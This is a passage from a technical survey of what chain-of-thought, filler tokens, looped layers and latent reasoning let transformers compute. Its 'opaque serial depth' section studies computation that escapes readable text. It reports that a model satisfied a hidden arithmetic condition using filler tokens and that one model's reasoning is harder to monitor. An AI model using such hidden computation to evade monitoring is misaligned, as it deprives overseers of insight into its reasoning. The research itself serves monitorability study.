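Known limits on Turing machines give little information about how many tokens a particular problem needs. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer with t tokens in about t² + n² steps, so a problem that requires n⁴ steps on a Turing machine would need a chain of roughly n² tokens. But Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, point out that virtually no specific problem has been unconditionally proved to need more than linear time. Proofs about particular problems therefore use simplified models of the transformer.

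*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes unique hard attention, where each head reads one position. In the table, Ω(n) means at least a constant multiple of n for large n.

| Problem | Tokens needed | Tokens that are enough | How the chain works |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY of n bits | Ω(n) | O(n) | Writes the parity of each prefix |
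| Any regular language outside AC0 | Ω(n) | O(n) | Writes the automaton's states |
| Multiplying two n-bit numbers | Ω(n), for the middle bit alone | O(n log n), for the whole product | Uses a Fourier transform |
| Median of n numbers | Ω(n) | O(n) | Lists the lower half in order |
| Reachability in a directed graph without cycles, with E edges and V points | Ω(E log V) | O(E log V) | Searches outward from the starting point |

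Each lower bound matches the length of the best known chain up to a logarithmic factor. The reachability bound is also linear in the input length, because each edge takes about 2 log V bits to write. Regular languages inside AC0 need no chain, so a regular language needs either no chain or one of linear length. The usual school method for multiplication would take about n² tokens.

A hard attention head reads only one position, but which position it reads can depend on the whole input. A model can therefore compute the AND of n bits without a chain of thought, by using one head to look for a 0 anywhere in the input. So the bounds above don't follow just from the fact that an answer can depend on every position.

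The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing some input bits so that each vector in the model depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n. With H heads in each of L layers, fixing at most c · H · L more bits then determines each token of the chain. If c · H · L were 1,000, fixing another tenth of the input would determine a chain of n/10,000 tokens, and the answer would be the same whatever the other bits were. AND can be settled this way, since a single 0 determines the answer, but parity can change as long as one bit is free.

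The lower bounds hold for any position encodings, and even if the model's vectors get longer as n grows. However, they are worst-case results and don't extend to softmax attention. Two softmax layers can express PARITY with no chain of thought, so not every transformer needs a linear-length chain for it.

Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers to solve PARITY on strings of up to 500 bits, shortening the chain by keeping only every k-th prefix parity. The models succeeded for k up to about 3. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic type of transformer could learn to solve any of these problems with a chain that grows more slowly than n.

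### Limited information flow

Tomlinson and colleagues assume a different restriction, on how much information a transformer can use accurately when it writes one token. Their model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), splits the tokens so far into a prefix and a suffix. The part that handles the suffix receives an *a*-bit summary of the prefix and can look up *b* prefix tokens. It must produce the next token wherever the split falls, and *a* and *b* stay constant as *n* grows.

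PARITY is easy under this restriction because one bit can hold the parity of the prefix. MAJORITY is hard because the answer can depend on the exact number of 1s in the prefix, which takes about log n bits to store. A chain of thought can get around the limit by breaking the problem into steps that each need only a little information.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove lower bounds on the length of such chains for three problems:

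| Problem | Tokens needed | Tokens that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY of n bits | Ω(n) | O(n log n) |
| Finding two numbers in a list of n that sum to zero with the last one, modulo n² | Ω(n) | O(n) |
| Reachability in a directed graph with n points and m edges | Ω(m) | O(n²) |

The proof constructs two inputs that have different answers but look the same to the model. Both contain many decoy tokens that attract its attention. There are more possible prefixes than summaries, so two prefixes must share a summary. If the model cannot distinguish the two inputs at the first step, it writes the same token for both. There are enough decoys for this to continue throughout a short chain, so the model gives the same final answer for both.

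For the upper bounds, Tomlinson and colleagues also require the model to be able to compute the summary itself in the same limited way. Otherwise the model could solve any problem, even an undecidable one, by copying out the input. One side would then contain a complete copy wherever the division fell, and the rules would place no limit on what that side could compute.

Some problems that are hard to solve in one step need only a short chain of thought. In pointer chasing, each position points to the next one to visit, and the number of chain-of-thought tokens grows with the number of jumps rather than with the length of the input.

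A softmax layer with log precision can compute MAJORITY in a single pass, so these lower bounds do not apply to every transformer. They apply to language models only if the models have a constant limit on information flow. Tests by Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that they do. GPT-5.2 used a number of reasoning tokens that grew about linearly with input size on all three problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more. Accuracy dropped substantially when the token budget was too small. These results don't prove that no model could use fewer tokens.

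The number of chain-of-thought steps a problem needs can depend heavily on the model used to analyze it. PARITY needs a linear number of steps under hard attention but none in the BAPO model, while reachability needs at least a linear number in both.

### One long chain or many short ones

A model can also use its tokens to write several independent chains and take a majority vote on the answer. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study this for graph connectivity, where the model must decide which of two points is connected to a starting point. They prove that if TC0 does not contain L, a vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing on the hardest cases. Threshold circuits can run all the chains in parallel and count the votes, so the procedure stays in TC0. By contrast, a single chain of polynomial length solves the problem.

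For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that each step can only look up the neighbors of one point. They argue that this describes how transformers search graphs but do not prove it. If the graph consists of two separate paths of length L, a chain with L − 1 lookups (99 when L is 100) always finds the answer, while a chain with (L − 2)/2 lookups (49 when L is 100) is right exactly half the time. Taking a majority vote over several of the shorter chains does not help, because each would still be right only half the time.

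They also find a large gap between one long chain and a vote over many short ones on graphs where a short chain might succeed by luck. Each graph has d stages, and each stage offers one path of length l and another of length 2l. A chain that always takes the shorter path needs about ld lookups, while a chain that chooses at random needs about 1.5ld. If each chain's budget is clearly below 1.5ld lookups, the number of chains needed for a reliable vote is exponential in d. A single chain of slightly more than 2ld lookups almost always succeeds. This result also assumes that the search moves outward from the starting point.

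A model may write a longer chain than a problem needs. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a similar task, finding the end of a path with directed edges. No constant number of steps is enough unless TC0 equals NC1, but one token per point is enough. With other weights, the model can move back and forth along the path for arbitrarily many steps and still give the right answer.

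### Memory and time

An ordinary chain of thought keeps every token, so a computation of T steps needs a context of about n + T tokens, even if the algorithm needs little memory at any one time. The total compute for attention grows roughly with the square of this length.

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets the model erase finished work. The model can write three special markers, one to open a subproblem, one to separate the working from the result, and one to close the subproblem. A fixed rule then deletes the working and all three markers, leaving only the result. Subproblems can contain further subproblems, like function calls in a program.

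Suppose a model is searching for values that satisfy a formula. It opens a subproblem in which the first variable is true and tries values for the others. If none work, the rule deletes that search and leaves only a note that this case failed. The model then tries the case where the first variable is false. The context has to hold only the current branch of the search, so in Yang and colleagues' analysis its length grows linearly with the number of variables instead of exponentially.

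| Task | Longest context without erasing | With erasing |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 |
| Quantified formulas, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses with 5 attributes | 151,192 | 3,335 |

Quantified formulas contain "for all" as well as "there is", and deciding whether they are true is PSPACE-complete. Einstein's puzzle asks which person lives in which house, based on a list of clues. On satisfiability with 10 variables, small transformers trained with erasing were always right. Those trained on the full chain were right 50 percent of the time, no better than models that answered immediately.

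Yang and colleagues also prove that a fixed transformer with this rule can simulate a Turing machine that takes T steps and uses S tape cells, while generating O(T) tokens in total and keeping only O(S) in context at a time. The result of one subproblem can start the next, so the model can continue from summaries, as in Brösamle and Eckstein's variant. A summary takes about S tokens, so writing one every S steps adds only about one token per step.

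Erasing adds a little computation, because the model must recompute the stored keys and values of each result it keeps. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) reports that a reasoning syntax can improve accuracy after fine-tuning, independent of any memory savings. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's rule with a memory outside the context.

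A sliding window is simpler, since it drops the oldest token whenever the model writes a new one. The model must copy any information it still needs before that information leaves the window. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a model with a window of length s(n) can solve exactly the problems in SPACE(s(n)), if s(n) is at least n. However, simulating one step of the Turing machine can take about s(n) tokens, because the model may have to copy the whole tape. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduce this to O(s(n)^c), where c > 0 can be made arbitrarily small with enough heads and layers. For a million tape cells and c = 0.1, that is about 4 tokens per step instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) shows that models with sliding windows are Turing complete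 even without position encodings.

Small differences in how a model handles its context can change what it can compute. *Position* (2026) considers a fixed transformer that reads a window of fixed length as it moves along a longer sequence and appends new tokens to the end. If it appends one token for each position it moves, the unread part never gets longer than the input, and the system is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine with linear memory. Schuurmans and colleagues showed earlier that allowing up to two tokens per move makes such a system Turing complete, because the unread part can then grow.

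### What a million tokens allow

Amiri and colleagues note that some models have written millions of tokens for a single task. With a limit of one million tokens and one token per step, the longest computation a model can complete depends on the input length.

| Input length n | n log2 n | n² | n³ | Largest affordable power of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 664 | 10,000 | 1 million | n³ |
| 1,000 | about 10,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | n² |
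| 10,000 | about 133,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion | n^1.5 |
| 100,000 | about 1.7 million | 10 billion | 10^15 | n^1.2 |

For n = 1,000, tracking five cups takes about 1,000 tokens. Multiplying two 1,000-bit numbers takes about 10,000 tokens with the fast Fourier transform and a million with the school method. The n² chain for directed connectivity uses the whole million-token budget, and a textbook n³ algorithm for context-free recognition needs a thousand times more. If each step takes three tokens instead of one, an n² computation fits the budget only up to n = 577.

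At 100 tokens per second, a million tokens take just under three hours and a billion take about 116 days. Erasing finished work from the context does not reduce the number of tokens the model has to write. If an n³ computation on 1,000 symbols needs only 1,000 tape cells, a context of a few thousand tokens can be enough. Each token then attends to a few thousand others instead of up to a billion, but the model still has to write at least a billion tokens.

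## Adding computation without writing out steps

A chain of thought is slow because the model must generate each token before it can start the next. A transformer can also do extra computation without writing out steps, either by processing additional positions, which makes each layer wider, or by repeating its layers, which adds sequential rounds. A forward pass with extra width stays within TC0, but extra depth can take it beyond TC0 if TC0 differs from the classes above it.

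### Blank tokens add width

Padding means appending blank tokens, also called filler or pause tokens, to the input before the forward pass. Experiments often use dots or counting sequences. These tokens do not depend on the model's output, so the model can process them all in parallel with the same number of layers. If their number is polynomial in the input length n, the circuit that simulates the model still has polynomial size and constant depth, so the padded model stays in TC0.

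Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove the converse, that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve every problem in uniform TC0. The proof uses first-order logic with majority, whose sentences define exactly these problems. On an input of length n, a formula with k variables has n^k possible assignments of positions to variables, and the construction gives each assignment its own blank token. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula for all assignments at once.

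A transformer can check the sentence "every a has a b somewhere after it" on the string aab using nine blank tokens, one for each pair of positions (i, j), where i is the variable for the a and j is the variable for the b. Each token first checks whether position j comes after i and holds a b, which is true for (1, 3) and (2, 3). To evaluate "there is a j", each token then averages these results over the three tokens with the same i. The average is 1/3 for i = 1 and i = 2, and any value above zero means that a suitable j exists. For i = 3 the average is zero, but position 3 holds a b, so the requirement doesn't apply to it. All three positions therefore pass, and averaging over i gives 1, which means that the sentence is true. For a majority quantifier, the model would compare the average with one half.

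The theorem uses the same idealized attention and normalization as Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of Turing machines. It can also require an impractical amount of padding, such as a billion blank tokens for just three variables and a 1,000-token input.

Padding also lets a decoder simulate an encoder, whose positions can attend in both directions. For an encoder with ℓ layers, the decoder needs ℓ blocks of n blank tokens. Each block attends to the whole block before it, so every position can use information from later in the input. A padded decoder can therefore avoid Chen and colleagues' lower bound for L-step composition. For 1,024 lookups, the padded decoder needs about 21 layers and 21 blocks of padding instead of 1,025 layers.

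London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, simulate circuits using pause tokens. Each pause token represents a gate or a wire, and the position encodings describe the connections. One layer copies gate values to the wires, and the next combines them at the gates. When vector length grows like log n, these models solve exactly the problems in TC0 at log precision, and exactly those in AC0 at constant precision with rounding after every addition.

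At constant precision, London and Kanade also prove that pause tokens add power, provided that each input length can have its own weights and encodings. Circuits whose size is some fixed power of n can simulate all these transformers when they have no pause tokens, but some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. Pause tokens cannot replace layers, however, because for any number of layers, transformers with some larger fixed number can solve problems that the shallower ones cannot solve with any polynomial number of pause tokens. This result needs no unproved conjecture, because it rests on Håstad's theorem that deeper AC0 circuits are more powerful.

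### Filler tokens in current models

In early tests, commercial models did not benefit from replacing a chain of thought with dots. More recent models do, even without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite a test in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions with three successive lookups.

They tested four open-weight models themselves. Each prompt contained a question, some filler and the word "Answer:", so the model had to answer at once. One task was to add two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another was to solve a chain of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The table gives the accuracies they report for three of the models, in percent, without and with filler.

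| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a given number to one fact | 54 → 72 | – | – |
| Adding two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
| Giving a letter of a retrieved name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | – |
| Chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

The fourth model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task, from 43 to 47 percent, but not on addition.

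Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet helped about equally as filler, and scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. In a decoder, those positions cannot attend to the question, so computation there cannot use it.

Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions by applying the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers, which shows what token each vector would produce. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position in order, from lower layers to higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, the values still appeared in that order but were spread across the dots. In a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to give the model more room to compute within a single pass, as the theory of padding suggests, without adding sequential rounds.

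The model also uses what it computes at the dots. In the task with one fact, the researchers replaced the keys and values stored at 100 dots with those from another question. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases.

Gains from filler vary widely between models and tasks. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on multiplying four-digit numbers, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. Every kind of filler improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy at counting variables, but none improved it in nested arithmetic, where its accuracy without filler was very low.

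Extra computation may not explain all of the gain. In one test on multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The gain remained, although these positions could no longer compute anything specific to the question. They suggest that filler may also change how the model distributes its attention.

### Repeated layers add depth

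A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. The number of repetitions can grow with the input length without adding weights. With log2 n repetitions for an input of n tokens, or about 20 for a million tokens, the proof that a forward pass fits in TC0 no longer applies.

A transformer whose depth grows logarithmically with input length can recognize any regular language. Each input symbol corresponds to a table that maps each state of the automaton to the next state, and the model can combine these tables in pairs, as with the five cups.

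Doubling also solves directed graph connectivity. Suppose a path runs through nine points, numbered 0 to 8, with an edge from each to the next. The model starts with only these edges as connections. In each round, it connects u to v if u is already connected to some point w and w is already connected to v.

| Round | Longest connection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 edge | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 edges | 0 to 2, from 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 |
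| 2 | 4 edges | 0 to 4, from 0 to 2 and 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 0 to 8, from 0 to 4 and 4 to 8 |

A path of 1,000 edges takes 10 rounds, whereas the written depth-first search in the previous section can take about n² sequential tokens. Doubling saves time by doing more work in parallel. Each round tries every intermediate point w for every pair of points, which takes n³ checks, or a billion for 1,000 points. Padding can provide the space for these checks. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, credit Merrill and Sabharwal with proving that log n loops solve connectivity, while log n written tokens stay in TC0.

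Padding and looping together capture a whole series of classes. TC^d contains the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth O(log^d n) can solve. For every d of at least 1, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with polynomial padding and O(log^d n) loops solve exactly the problems in logspace-uniform TC^d. The proof has three steps:

1. Padding alone lets the model compute any reduction that first-order logic can express.
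2. Connectivity is NL-complete under these reductions, so log n loops let the model compute any reduction that needs only logarithmic memory.
3. Such a reduction turns any problem in TC^d into the evaluation of a threshold circuit of depth O(log^d n), which the model carries out level by level.

With d = 1, the class includes evaluating Boolean formulas, multiplying long series of matrices, deciding directed connectivity and recognizing any fixed context-free language. If the number of loops can be any fixed power of log n, the models solve exactly the problems in NC, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve. Theorists expect some problems in P to lie outside NC. If they are right, P-complete problems such as general circuit evaluation need more loops than any fixed power of log n.

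### Feeding hidden vectors back

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", generates a chain step by step but uses the last layer's vector directly as the next input instead of converting it to a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most 16 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. One vector can thus carry many intermediate results at once.

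In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) compare written steps with latent thought, which includes both Coconut and looped transformers. They represent a computation as a graph in which each node combines earlier results. A written chain computes one node per token, so its length grows with the size of the graph. Latent thought can compute all nodes of a level together, so the number of iterations grows only with the graph's depth. For example, combining 64 permutations in pairs takes 63 nodes but only six levels. The model needs long vectors to hold a whole level at once, and the construction lets the number of parameters grow with the size of the graph.

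With log^k n iterations, latent thought at log precision solves exactly the problems in non-uniform TC^k, while chain of thought with the same number of written tokens solves only problems in TC^(k−1). The second bound follows from the previous section's argument that a constant-depth circuit can try every chain of log n tokens at once. With a million input tokens and k = 2, a chain of 400 tokens splits into 20 blocks of 20 tokens, and one constant-depth circuit can compute each block. Latent thought is therefore strictly more powerful for the same number of steps if TC^(k−1) differs from TC^k.

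Xu and Sato also trained looped transformers and models that write out a chain of thought on four tasks that parallel algorithms can solve quickly. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 permutations | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100 |
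| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

On the permutation task, six loops equals log2 64. With four loops, the model was right about once in 120 attempts, which matches guessing among the 120 arrangements of five objects. Loops were sometimes more accurate than written chains, but the longest chains did best on connectivity and edit distance.

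A loop takes more computation than a written step because it recomputes every position, while a written token needs new computation at only one position. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take about the same time, because generating tokens one at a time leaves much of the hardware idle.

### Random choices

A written chain may have an advantage when an algorithm needs randomness, because the model makes a random choice each time it samples a token. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, is deterministic until the model produces an output token.

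The formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) is true for 7 of the 16 possible assignments. Counting the solutions of such formulas exactly is #P-complete. A randomized algorithm can estimate the number to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time, and a model can carry out that algorithm in a written chain of thought. No one knows a deterministic algorithm with the same guarantee.

Approximate counting also lets a model draw random solutions. To make every solution equally likely, the model must choose each value with probability proportional to the number of solutions that remain after that choice. In the example, five of the seven solutions have x1 = 1, so it should choose 1 with probability 5/7. When Xu and Sato trained models to produce random colorings of a graph, the model that wrote out a chain of thought came closer to producing all valid colorings equally often than the looped model,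 which favored a smaller set.

Polynomially many written steps can approximate some counts and distributions that latent thought cannot approximate in polynomially many iterations, assuming that some approximate counting problems have efficient randomized schemes but no efficient deterministic ones. This assumption is much less secure than TC0 ≠ NC1, because many complexity theorists expect efficient deterministic algorithms to match efficient randomized ones. If they do, the separation disappears. The advantage also comes from the random draws rather than from the text, since a latent model that received random bits with its input could run the same algorithms.

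### Opaque serial depth

In an ordinary transformer, information from a later layer can reach an earlier one only through a token. A sequential computation too long for one forward pass must therefore go through the text, where people can read it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out between interpretable steps such as written tokens.

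The researchers measure this length as the depth of a circuit whose gates each combine at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes about log2 n levels. In principle, the depth is that of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. No practical method finds this circuit, so they calculate upper bounds from circuits they can construct.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log2 T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling T adds 20.

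Other architectures allow much longer paths. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors and C the number of latent steps.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Transformer with a latent chain | O(C · L(log T + log D)) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that persists between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

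The depth bound for recurrent networks is far too high for linear ones, because combining their matrices in pairs makes the depth grow with log T instead of T.

The result also depends on which steps count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, for instance, generates text by revising a block of tokens over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives it a bound of 23,571 if people can interpret the block's intermediate versions and 608,016 if they cannot. The bound for a comparable Gemma 4 model is 21,235.

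In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific rule. A step counts as interpretable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable content there, such as text or code, and developers have not since added other kinds of output or trained the model to encode other data in the tokens. The depth can therefore be calculated before training, but it does not change if ordinary training later makes the text illegible.

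Their approximation for a standard transformer is

L · (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17),

where d is the vector length, S is the number of tokens and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. Running all the layers four times would raise it to 20,640, and 1,000 latent steps would raise it to about 5 million. Sheffield and colleagues find no open-source model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

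Looping can add even more depth if the repetitions share stored keys and values. In some designs, the first repetition at a new token can read what the last repetition stored at earlier tokens. Results can then pass from later layers back to earlier ones without being written out as text, so the opaque serial depth can grow with the length of the text.

Outsiders have to rely on what developers disclose about closed models. Sheffield and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that GPT-6 Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. They add that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models and that some reports describe a looped architecture, but they consider the cause of the difficulty unclear.

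Opaque serial depth does not limit width, so filler tokens can support computation that the text does not reveal while barely changing that depth. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, when given filler tokens, satisfied a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. People with access to a model's internal vectors may still be able to detect such computation. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values at filler positions in 82 to 94 percent of cases, using a method that needs neither training nor the correct answers. But their tasks had clearly defined intermediate values, and hidden computation on less structured problems may be harder to decode.

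## What training finds, with and without a chain of thought

An expressivity bound covers every setting of a transformer's weights, but training reaches only some of them. To compare the theory with practice, researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on problems inside and outside TC0, with and without a chain of thought. More recently, they have begun to prove which solutions training finds.

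### Arithmetic, equations and dynamic programming

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They prove that, if TC0 differs from NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate every arithmetic expression or solve every system of linear equations in one forward pass, even if its vectors grow polynomially with input length. When the transformer writes out intermediate steps, it can do both tasks with vectors of constant length, using five layers for expressions and four for equations.

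All numbers are remainders modulo a prime, which keeps the vocabulary finite. Modulo 11, for example, 1 − 2 is 10 and 5 × 10 is 6, so the model can write

1 + 5 × (1 − 2) = 1 + 5 × 10 = 1 + 6 = 7.

Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression, so the number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the expression's length.

Feng and colleagues extend the result to dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into subproblems and solves each one after those it depends on. A transformer of constant size can write out such a computation if there are polynomially many subproblems, each depends on a constant number of input tokens and earlier results, and small neural networks can approximate the functions involved. In this proof, the model outputs numbers directly instead of choosing tokens from a vocabulary.

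They also argue that some fixed context-free language cannot be recognized in a single pass unless TC0 equals P, because context-free recognition is P-complete. But it is P-complete only when the grammar is part of the input, so for a fixed language the argument needs the stronger conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. Under that conjecture, the five-cup problem is an example of such a language, since every regular language is also context-free.

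The experiments used transformers with vectors of length 256, trained on four tasks. Each dataset had a million training examples and 100,000 separate test examples.

| Task | Input sizes | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions modulo 11 | 4, 5 or 6 operators | The expression after each operation |
| Linear equations modulo 11 | 3, 4 or 5 variables | The equations after eliminating each variable |
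| Longest increasing subsequence | 50, 80 or 100 numbers | For each number, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there |
| Edit distance between two strings | 12, 16 or 20 letters on average | The distances between all beginnings of the two strings |

Three-layer models that wrote out the steps were almost always right on all four tasks. Models with three, four or five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60 percent. Their accuracy usually rose with the number of layers and fell as the inputs got longer. Another three-layer model, trained to write out the steps for expressions with 1 to 15 operators, still performed well on expressions with 16 to 18.

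These results fit the theory, but the theory does not predict failure at such small sizes. An expression with six operators takes at most six rounds of simplification, which a transformer with enough layers could carry out in one pass. Feng and colleagues also do not prove a lower bound for longest increasing subsequences or edit distance.

The models that wrote out steps had more information to learn from, as well as extra computation. For a sequence of 100 numbers, their training data contained 100 intermediate results, while the data for direct answers contained only the final length. The additional information alone might have made the task easier to learn.

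### Extra labels and extra computation

Li and colleagues separated these two advantages by training models in three settings. In the "base" setting, the model learned only to give the answer. In the "cot" setting, it learned to write the intermediate results one at a time and could read them back. In the "hint" setting, it learned to output the same results at the positions of the input tokens, but could not read them back.

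For example, the running totals of 3, 5 and 6 modulo 7 are 3, 1 and 0. With a chain of thought, the model writes 3, adds 5 to get 1, then adds 6 to get 0. With hints, it must compute all three totals in the same forward pass. It therefore gets the same labels as with a chain of thought, but no extra sequential computation.

Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each input length, using a million batches of 64 new examples. The models had vectors of length 512, and the number of layers varied. A chain of thought counted as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly.

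| Task | Intermediate results | Without a chain of thought | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 7 | Running totals | Models with few layers did well with hints at moderate lengths | More accurate, especially on long inputs |
| Composing permutations of five objects | The composition so far | Mostly about 20 percent, the same as guessing one of five numbers | Learned well |
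| Squaring a number repeatedly, modulo a prime below 1,000 | Each square | Hard to learn | One layer was enough |
| Evaluating a circuit | The value of each gate | Less accurate, especially with few layers | Much more accurate with few layers |

Hints generally improved accuracy over the base setting, so the extra labels helped. But on permutations, repeated squaring and circuits, a chain of thought was always better than hints, most clearly in models with few layers. The benefit of a chain of thought therefore does not come only from the extra labels.

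### Parity and longer inputs

Two softmax layers can express PARITY, and Li and colleagues found that even one layer could learn addition modulo 2 at the lengths they tested. But they trained a separate model for each length, so their results do not show whether a model would be correct on strings longer than those it was trained on.

In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to solve PARITY without written steps. The models succeeded at their training lengths, but accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, on strings only slightly longer. This happened with two common types of position encoding and also without any.

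Hahn and Rofin proposed an explanation in 2024 based on sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own. For 101-bit strings, the sensitivity of PARITY is always 101, while that of MAJORITY averages only about 8 over all strings, because most are not close to a tie.

When attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. To compute PARITY, the rest of the model must turn this small difference into the opposite answer. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for long inputs, weights that make the output this sensitive are isolated points in weight space, and small changes to them greatly increase the error. Training is therefore biased toward less sensitive functions, even though weights that compute PARITY exist.

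Writing out intermediate steps avoids this difficulty. For the input 0101, the model writes the parity after each bit, which gives 0110. Each new token depends only on the next input bit and the previous parity, so the sensitivity of each step stays constant however long the string is.

The model still has to find the right input bit at every step. When Cho and colleagues' models wrote out their steps, they generalized to strings of 35 bits with either no position encoding or FIRE, a learned encoding of relative positions. Position Coupling gave nearly perfect results on strings of up to 100 bits. It assigns the same position number to an input bit and the parity the model writes for it, so the model can match them directly.

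Cho and colleagues used the same approach for adding many numbers. To add 57, 48 and 96, the model writes the running totals 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed. Every digit gets two position numbers, one for its place within its number and one for which number it belongs to. During training, a random offset shifts all the position numbers, so the model also learns to use the ones it needs for longer inputs.

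Six-layer models were trained to write out steps while adding up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. With Position Coupling, their median accuracy was at least 90 percent on sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. Models that wrote the same steps but used FIRE or no position encoding failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. For multiplication, models trained on factors of up to ten digits had a median accuracy of at least 78.55 percent when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits.

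Adding many numbers and multiplying two numbers are both in TC0, so these improvements do not require computation beyond TC0. The steps help because each new token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. But Position Coupling also gives the model part of the solution, since a person who already knows the algorithm decides which tokens belong together.

### Learning to track a state by gradient descent

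Earlier proofs that training can find a chain of thought covered only tasks in TC0, such as PARITY. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can also find one for an NC1-complete task.

Their inputs are lists of equations such as x1 = g1(x0) and x2 = g2(x1), followed by the value of x0. The model must write the values of x1, x2 and so on. In the NC1-complete version, each g is a permutation of several cups and the values give the position of one cup. Solving this for every cup in parallel would give the whole arrangement, so tracking one cup is just as far outside TC0 as the five-cup problem.

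The model has one layer with softmax attention and no position encoding. Training uses correct written steps and has two stages:

1. Only the feedforward block learns, on problems with one move. Attention is uniform, which causes no problems because the input contains only the move and the starting value. The block learns to apply any move to any value.
2. Only attention learns, starting with problems that have two moves. It learns to find the current value and the equation that contains the current variable.

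The feedforward block works the same way on longer problems because it always applies one move to one value. But longer problems contain more irrelevant equations, and attention gives each of them a little weight, so the length the model can handle depends on how strongly attention concentrates on the relevant equations.

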